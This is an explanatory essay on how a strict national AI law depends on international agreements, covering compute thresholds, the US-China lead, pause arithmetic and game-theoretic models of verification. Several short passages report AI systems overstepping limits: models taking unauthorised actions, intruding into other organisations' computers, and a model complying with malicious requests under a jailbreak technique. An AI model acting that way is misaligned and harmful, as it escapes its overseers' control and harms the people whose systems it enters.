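# International coalitions and monitoring behind a strict national AI regime

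## Why a strict national AI law depends on other countries

A strict national AI regime is a set of binding limits, such as licensing, a speed limit, a pause or a ban, that one country places on the development of advanced artificial intelligence on its own territory. Several proposals of this kind reached American politics in 2026. Like any national law, they would bind the people and companies within their reach but leave foreign competitors free to continue. Whether a strict regime can last therefore depends on which other countries accept similar limits, how they check on one another, and what they do when one of them cheats.

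### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, is among the strictest proposals. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, but the sponsors' definition has shifted. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, the definition covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The change matters because AI that matches people at many tasks is considerably closer to being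 built than AI that surpasses them.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would extend to much less powerful systems. The Standard reported that the House version generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

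The bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Casar told reporters that others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A critical article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), pointed out that the sponsors had described current models as able to automate research, so by their own account the bill would ban AI that companies already have. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explained as the forced dissolution of the company and loss of its charter.

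The bill from Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would pursue those agreements with the State Department. But the US pause would take effect even without such agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to the pause for that reason, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

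Both versions are still in committee, the Senate bill (S. 5493) in Commerce and the House bill (H.R. 10538) in Oversight. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. For the next Congress, Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems.

### Milder proposals, and the administration's objections

Some of the milder proposals come from the companies that a law would bind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* listed them, companies would have to:

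- assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- submit models to independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe ones;
- admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees;
- possibly wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors;
- meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement and gives people time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day waiting period, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

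On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published a shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could move as safety techniques improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Like Sanders and Casar, Altman and Brockman accept that there should be a ceiling, but their proposal is much vaguer. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted.

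President Donald Trump's administration opposes broad, binding regulation. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. Trump also signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). His reasons are partly economic. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The other reason is rivalry. In the same week, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also directed officials to write "super intelligence"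 instead of "artificial intelligence", so in recent US government documents the term often means AI in general. The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban a profound mistake that would cost Americans medical breakthroughs and higher productivity.

### Compute, chips and thresholds

The number 10^25 in the House bill refers to compute, the computing work that goes into AI, counted in single arithmetic operations (often written FLOP). Training is the stage that builds a model: computers adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights or parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a fragment of a word. For a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens,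 this gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations.

AI chips are processors that specialise in this arithmetic. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, one chip would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, while ten thousand would need about a month. Developers therefore gather chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Another Sanders bill would halt their construction. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, it covers sites that use AI at scale, as well as those above 20 megawatts that can feed at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that have advanced liquid cooling. Ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling would draw around 15 megawatts, so a site below the 20-megawatt threshold could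 still reach 10^25 operations within weeks.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and the same threshold can carry very different rules. Under the House bill, a developer would have to stop work at 10^25 operations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June 2026, in which the same figure triggers audits and disclosure, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An older and milder Senate bill, S. 2938, would require federal testing above 10^26 operations.

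All these figures are proxies for how dangerous a model is, and they become less reliable as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below the threshold. This is why the House bill provides for yearly adjustment, and why Anthropic wants to move eventually to thresholds based on capability. Yet capability is harder for an outsider to measure. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reported that OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so third parties cannot confirm them. A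 rival government would not accept these weaknesses, even if a company's regulator might.

Chips are easier to control than trained models or training methods because they are physical. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool them, and even two governments that distrust each other can count the machines in a room. A trained model is a file, and a new training method may fit into a few pages or a researcher's memory. Copying either costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Controlling chips does not stop an idea from spreading, but it can limit who can use the idea at scale.

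### Four ways a national rule comes undone

Even if every company in a country obeys a strict AI law, rivals abroad may continue. This concern, mainly about China, has been one of the central arguments against sweeping American limits. Its force depends on the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some people who want regulation share the concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and could imagine a temporary pause lasting years, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused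 too, and that Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. These offers commit them to little unless someone can verify that others have paused or slowed down.

Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, and noted that Amodei pairs this argument with support for three bills, including the Chip Security Act. The argument is persuasive for a wait of 60 to 90 days but much weaker for a pause with no fixed end, because any lead eventually runs out.

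Companies and researchers can also move. A developer might set up a subsidiary in a country without AI limits and hire its staff there, and the threat of dissolution does little to deter a firm chartered abroad. The Sanders-Casar bill forbids funding a banned system as well as building one, so an American who invested in such a project abroad might still face prosecution if prosecutors learned of the investment and could prove it. Know-how is harder to contain, since researchers who emigrate take it with them. But a frontier developer needs a great many chips and the electricity to run them, which limits the countries it could move to.

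A developer can also use foreign machines without leaving home. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and by the arithmetic above, a run of 10^25 operations would take a month on ten thousand rented H100s. An engineer could send the code and data to a data centre abroad and download the finished weights. A national law can forbid residents to do this, but the foreign owner of the computers has no duty to ask what a customer is training unless the owner's own government imposes one. American legislators have begun to notice the problem. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the plan that the bill calls for must include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs.

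The remaining route is copying. Rivals may use stolen model weights, read published research, or use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one and requires little more than access to the stronger model's public service. Amodei has called for better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Copying works only while the leader keeps making advances, so a pause at the frontier would also slow rivals who depend on imitation. That favours strict regimes, but a pause would not slow rivals who can make the next advance themselves.

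A government acting alone can reduce copying by improving security at its own laboratories, and it can make chips scarcer abroad if it controls part of their supply. To limit relocation and the use of rented computers abroad, it needs help from the countries that would host the work. A domestic law has no power over a rival country's own programme.

### Agreeing, verifying and enforcing

An international deal involves three tasks that its advocates tend to conflate, although success at one does not bring success at the others. Governments first have to agree on a limit, such as a compute threshold or a waiting period. They then have to verify that states keep to it, using evidence that a distrustful rival can accept. They also have to enforce it by ensuring that a state loses more than it gains from a violation.

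Sanders has urged Trump to sit down with Xi Jinping, China's leader, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev. That precedent shows that countries can agree on a treaty and verify it, and the treaty can still fail later. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and inspectors confirmed on site that both sides destroyed them. Decades later, the United States concluded that Russia had built a forbidden missile. It failed to bring Russia back into compliance and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

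Much of the recent debate on AI deals with reaching an international agreement but not with verifying it. Altman said in September that international coordination was the clearest area in which OpenAI would need government support, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. But the November statement offered no means of checking on foreign laboratories. Representative Ro Khanna came closer to the practical problem by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections" as well as safety standards. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would start with verification. They are unsure whether a slowdown's benefits outweigh its harms, but they want the United States to speed up the development of verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement later. That order makes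 sense because few states will promise a rival restraint if they cannot check what the rival is doing.

### Credible to whom

A strict regime is credible when those who rely on it have good reason to expect it to hold. A rival government needs evidence it can examine for itself, about secret and military projects as well as commercial ones. It also needs some assurance that the next president or Congress will not undo the limit, and that the country will act if somebody else breaks it. A law that goes too far can be less credible. If it forbids systems that companies already sell, as Reason claims the Sanders-Casar bill does, foreign officials may well doubt that any administration would enforce it fully.

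Voters and companies at home need other assurances. Companies need to know that their competitors face the same restrictions. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and said that its pause in training in September set it back against competitors. Voters have to believe that the restraint improves safety and does not merely hand the lead to another country. Some critics distrust the regulator itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan leaves open who would control officials with the power to shut down a model, as Freedom Bunker reported. Measures that satisfy a foreign government can also make domestic concerns worse. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might do a great deal to reassure Beijing, but the company that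 owns it would worry about what information they were taking home.

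## How long one country can hold back alone

A country that leads in AI can slow down for a while without falling behind, but each month of restraint uses up some of its lead. How long it can hold back alone depends first on how many months ahead it is. Estimates made in 2026 put that lead at anywhere from almost nothing to about a year.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the centre tested that model in April 2026 and found it about as capable as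 GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had evaluated until then.

CAISI treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model one ability score. The lag is how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek's model appeared only two months behind on the benchmarks the company chose for its own report. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

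The choice of benchmarks made just as much difference for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it less than two months behind the US frontier on an index weighted mostly toward short coding problems and agent tasks, but four to five months behind on Epoch's broader index. The gap was wider in hacking. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) describes a joint British and American test in which leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

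Some of the smallest reported gaps between American and Chinese models are given as percentages, and a small percentage can represent many months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145, a difference of 5 percent. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so those seven points represented roughly six months of progress.

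The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap is shrinking. It put leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). But all these comparisons rely on models that are available for testing. American companies often wait months to release their best models, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead. Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap may even be widening out of public view, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported. Adding ChinaTalk's two months to Epoch's seven gives a lead of nine months, which is also within Amodei's range of six to twelve.

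### What nine months would buy

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed. After t months the rival has made t months of progress and the leader only s × t. The rival draws level when t = L + st, which gives

t = L / (1 − s).

| Lead | Full stop (s = 0) | Half speed (s = 0.5) | Three-quarter speed (s = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
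| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but in this simple model it does not give safety work more time, because the total delay always equals the lead. A leader that is nine months ahead can go at half speed for 18 months before its rivals catch up. It makes nine months of progress in that time, so it ends up nine months behind where it would have been, the same delay as from a full stop.

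That is less than most advocates of a slowdown want. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks many years are necessary. The American lead is much shorter than that, so *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

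Milder measures would use up less of a country's lead. Lifland's group estimated that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but even a five-month delay would leave part of a nine-month lead.

The usual measurements may also understate how long a full stop could last. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but the possible length of a pause depends on how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the usual measure. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates that Chinese models would not match it until March 2027, eleven months later. This forecast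 extends past trends, which a pause might well break.

### Imitation and automated research

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what the leader does. However, Chinese developers benefit considerably from being close behind American ones. They can use distillation, buy older training data at a discount, and skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in compute should produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation erases about half of that lead.

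If the rival slows to a fraction r of its former speed, the lead lasts L / (r − s) months, as long as r is greater than s. With the leader at half speed and the rival at three quarters, a nine-month lead lasts 36 months. Nobody knows the value of r, and IFP's estimate rests on scarce evidence about distillation. Nor would r fall at once, because a pause leaves existing American models on the market, and a follower can keep learning from them until it has nearly caught up. Longer delays before public release would slow the rival sooner, since they keep new models from imitators for longer, and ChinaTalk expects them to preserve the lead or even widen it. But they do not slow development inside the companies, where some of the most serious accidents could happen.

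Limits on compute may also reduce the American lead by less than they seem to. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. A rule that halved the compute of American developers would then shorten the lead by about three months, as a one-time loss rather than a yearly one. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could therefore regulate without waiting for China.

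Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards against copying have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

Automated research also increases the amount of progress in each month of a lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a year's lead used to. Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that China is fewer months behind, "but the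 months are denser now". Faster research can also reduce how long a country can pause before losing its lead. If Chinese developers automated their own research and doubled their speed while the Americans stood still, a nine-month lead would be gone in four and a half months.

### What a country can impose abroad

A government can make demands beyond its borders without a treaty, starting with its own citizens and companies. Since January 2025, for example, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from most investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. A strict regime could also forbid citizens to work on such systems abroad, though it would struggle to find out who was doing so.

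Access to a large market gives a government some power over foreign companies too. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the European market. But the Act exempts military systems, as well as research and development before a model goes on sale. It would not apply to a model that a Chinese laboratory offered only to Chinese customers or built for the army.

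Governments can also exercise control through cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. Such a rule matters because Chinese developers rent some of their compute abroad. It would cover American providers and their resellers, but customers could still use a foreign competitor.

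Companies may respond to strict rules by leaving. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took back the threat within days. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both episodes concerned where a company offers its products, not where it develops them. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, did relocate from China to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury had asked about an American investment in the company. But it built its product on other companies' models and, unlike a frontier developer, had no giant data centres to leave behind.

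### The dispute over going first

Opponents of unilateral restraint believe it would hand the lead to a less careful state. David Sacks, a White House adviser, took Kimi K3 as proof that the United States must not slow itself down through excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns in more detail that China's government could use the best models for repression and war, and that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety tests. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests in a CAISI test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

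These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that the United States has to develop AI as fast as it can. A lead provides a margin for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. According to The Indian Express, Amodei argued in September that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance, and that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. His timetable is awkward because, in the same essay, he feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, well before those three to five years are up.

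Supporters of going first reply that much of the danger comes from the leader's own systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions into other organisations' computers by the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which the companies disclosed between July and September 2026. American restraint would reduce this kind of risk even if China did nothing. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. On the simple arithmetic above, three months of talks would use up a third of a nine-month lead, which seems a tolerable loss for finding out whether a deal is possible.

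It is much less certain that China would believe the signal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is unsurprising, since Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with support for export controls. A binding American pause would be a bigger sacrifice and so harder to dismiss as a trick, but the export controls would still give Beijing grounds for suspicion.

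### The company pauses of 2026

Several companies have tried restraint on a small scale. In August OpenAI paused some of its work, and Altman said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic did not follow at first, maintaining that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed two weeks later that it had paused some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because its researchers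 had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited these early pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that both companies had endorsed. If they were right, public commitments can spread restraint among American rivals that watch one another closely. The pauses are much weaker evidence about China, because they were too short and too limited to threaten the American lead.

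Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But other research continued, and Lifland's model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly low. Investors did not seem to mind the postponement, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after their stock market debut.

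Anthropic's record also shows how easily voluntary restraint can lapse. An earlier version of its safety policy required it to pause training more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. The company dropped that requirement in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

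## When rivals can rely on each other's limits

A government that signs an AI agreement would face the same competitive pressure as Anthropic did. It might keep its word while a rival secretly breaks the deal. How far two rivals can rely on each other's limits depends on how much either could gain by cheating and how soon the other would find out and respond.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries agree to limit AI development and one of them considers breaking the limit in secret. Let compliance be worth zero. A violation that nobody detects brings a gain G, and a detected one brings a loss L. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

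(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is better when this amount is negative, which means

p > G / (G + L).

In a made-up example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, a state can expect to lose by cheating if the probability of detection is above 25 percent. With a penalty of only 5, the probability has to exceed 67 percent. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspections, up to a point. The penalty here is the loss L, which covers everything that follows detection, including the other side's decision to resume its own programme.

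This works only while G stays moderate. If a government believes that the winner of an AI race takes everything, G might be 1,000 instead of 10. A penalty of 30 would then require detection in 97 percent of cases, and lowering that to 25 percent would require a penalty of 3,000. No trade sanction comes close to that, and a country that had won everything might never face the penalty.

The size of G depends partly on belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the view that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, for instance by finding and destroying its rivals' nuclear submarines. It also cites sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. When Trump repeats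 that whoever wins AI wins, he gives Beijing a reason to assume Washington would cheat.

### Breakout against detection

A violator gains almost as much from a breach that inspectors discover too late as from one they never discover. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from its first breach, to gain a decisive result. Within that time, the other side has to notice the breach, confirm the evidence, and respond effectively. If breakout takes 12 months and these steps take nine, there are three months to spare. If faster research cuts breakout to six months, the response will come three months too late, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

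Breakout time also depends on how the violator cheats. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. A country that diverts chips from a lawful data centre can skip construction and start training at once, although a single training run would not necessarily be decisive.

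The time a cheater would need to catch up may shrink during a pause, even while everybody complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause in which one country is six months behind the other. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated, because 81 percent of its progress had come from the leader's advances, and this help fades as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. After 24 months, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.74 months, although neither side's AI had improved during the pause.

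A shorter window requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost rules out cooperation from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

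Gan had to assume what each government values, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Still, the mechanism is a problem for long pauses, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed from 2035 to 2040. A pause in training that leaves countries free to accumulate chips becomes easier to break every month, so a durable agreement would have to limit chip stocks or tighten its monitoring over time.

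### The assurance game

So far compliance has counted as zero, as though a government gained nothing from restraint itself. But a government that fears advanced AI has its own reasons to hold back. Suppose that racing alone is worth 10 to a country and costs its rival 10, and that these effects cancel out if both race. Any race also exposes both countries to a danger that they value at D. The danger comes from the most advanced system, so a second racer does not add to it. Country A then faces these payoffs, which are again only illustrative:

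| | Small danger (D = 4) | Large danger (D = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 6 | −5 |
| Only B races | −14 | −25 |
| Both race | −4 | −15 |

When the danger is small, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is large, A prefers to hold back as long as B does, since 0 is better than −5. If B races, A would still rather race too, since −15 is better than −25. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will.

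In this example, A does better by holding back if the probability that B will do the same exceeds 10/D, which is 67 percent when D is 15 and 33 percent when D is 30. The more both governments fear AI, the less evidence they need about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A would gain from breaking an agreement even if it were certain that B would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties as well as information.

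The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A rates the danger at 15 and B rates it at 4, B will race no matter what A does, and A's restraint will only help B get ahead.

### What the race models find

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version with a frontrunner and a laggard, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments consider the harm from losing control great enough, both pause without needing assurance that the other will. If they consider it small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the model can produce an assurance game, or a situation where the frontrunner pauses out of caution and the laggard tries to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable moratorium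 are limited now, but that growing concern about AI is improving them.

A model of two competing companies also turns on the level of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the top speed of AI development, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk from racing in one number, h, and find two cutoffs:

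- if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint from a level start is impossible;
- if h is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves;
- if h is above (1 − g)α, restraint can sustain itself but unconditional racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both and so favours restraint.

Secrecy matters in the same model because a company that can hide its progress for a time T gains a lead of (1 − g) × T before its rival can react. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy give a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. For intermediate risks, restraint survives only if the delay stays below a certain maximum, and for risks below the lower cutoff, no inspection is fast enough to sustain it.

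Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop racing for good but suspect their rival never will. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, and when it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Very fast detection removes this problem. Both of their models describe companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may apply to the United States and China.

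All these results follow from assumed payoffs, so they cannot establish which game Washington and Beijing are playing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at AI talks in Geneva in 2024, recalled that the Chinese side did not take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he added that more Chinese researchers now take them seriously, but that Beijing might still treat an American slowdown as an opportunity. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

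American officials have a similar fear. Trump and his advisers argue that China might promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to pull ahead, according to NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S* (2026). Yet Rendall and colleagues do not think China has been bent on racing to superintelligence so far. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote in September that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This demand may be a delaying tactic, but a player in an assurance game would also make it.

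### Inspections that reveal too much

Since more inspection raises the chance of detection, rivals could in principle inspect each other until cheating no longer pays. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating. But they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If τ is the probability that monitoring catches a violation, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

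τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

A stronger temptation to cheat raises the minimum level of inspection needed. Valuable secrets close to the inspected weapons lower the maximum level the inspected side will accept. If the maximum falls below the minimum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

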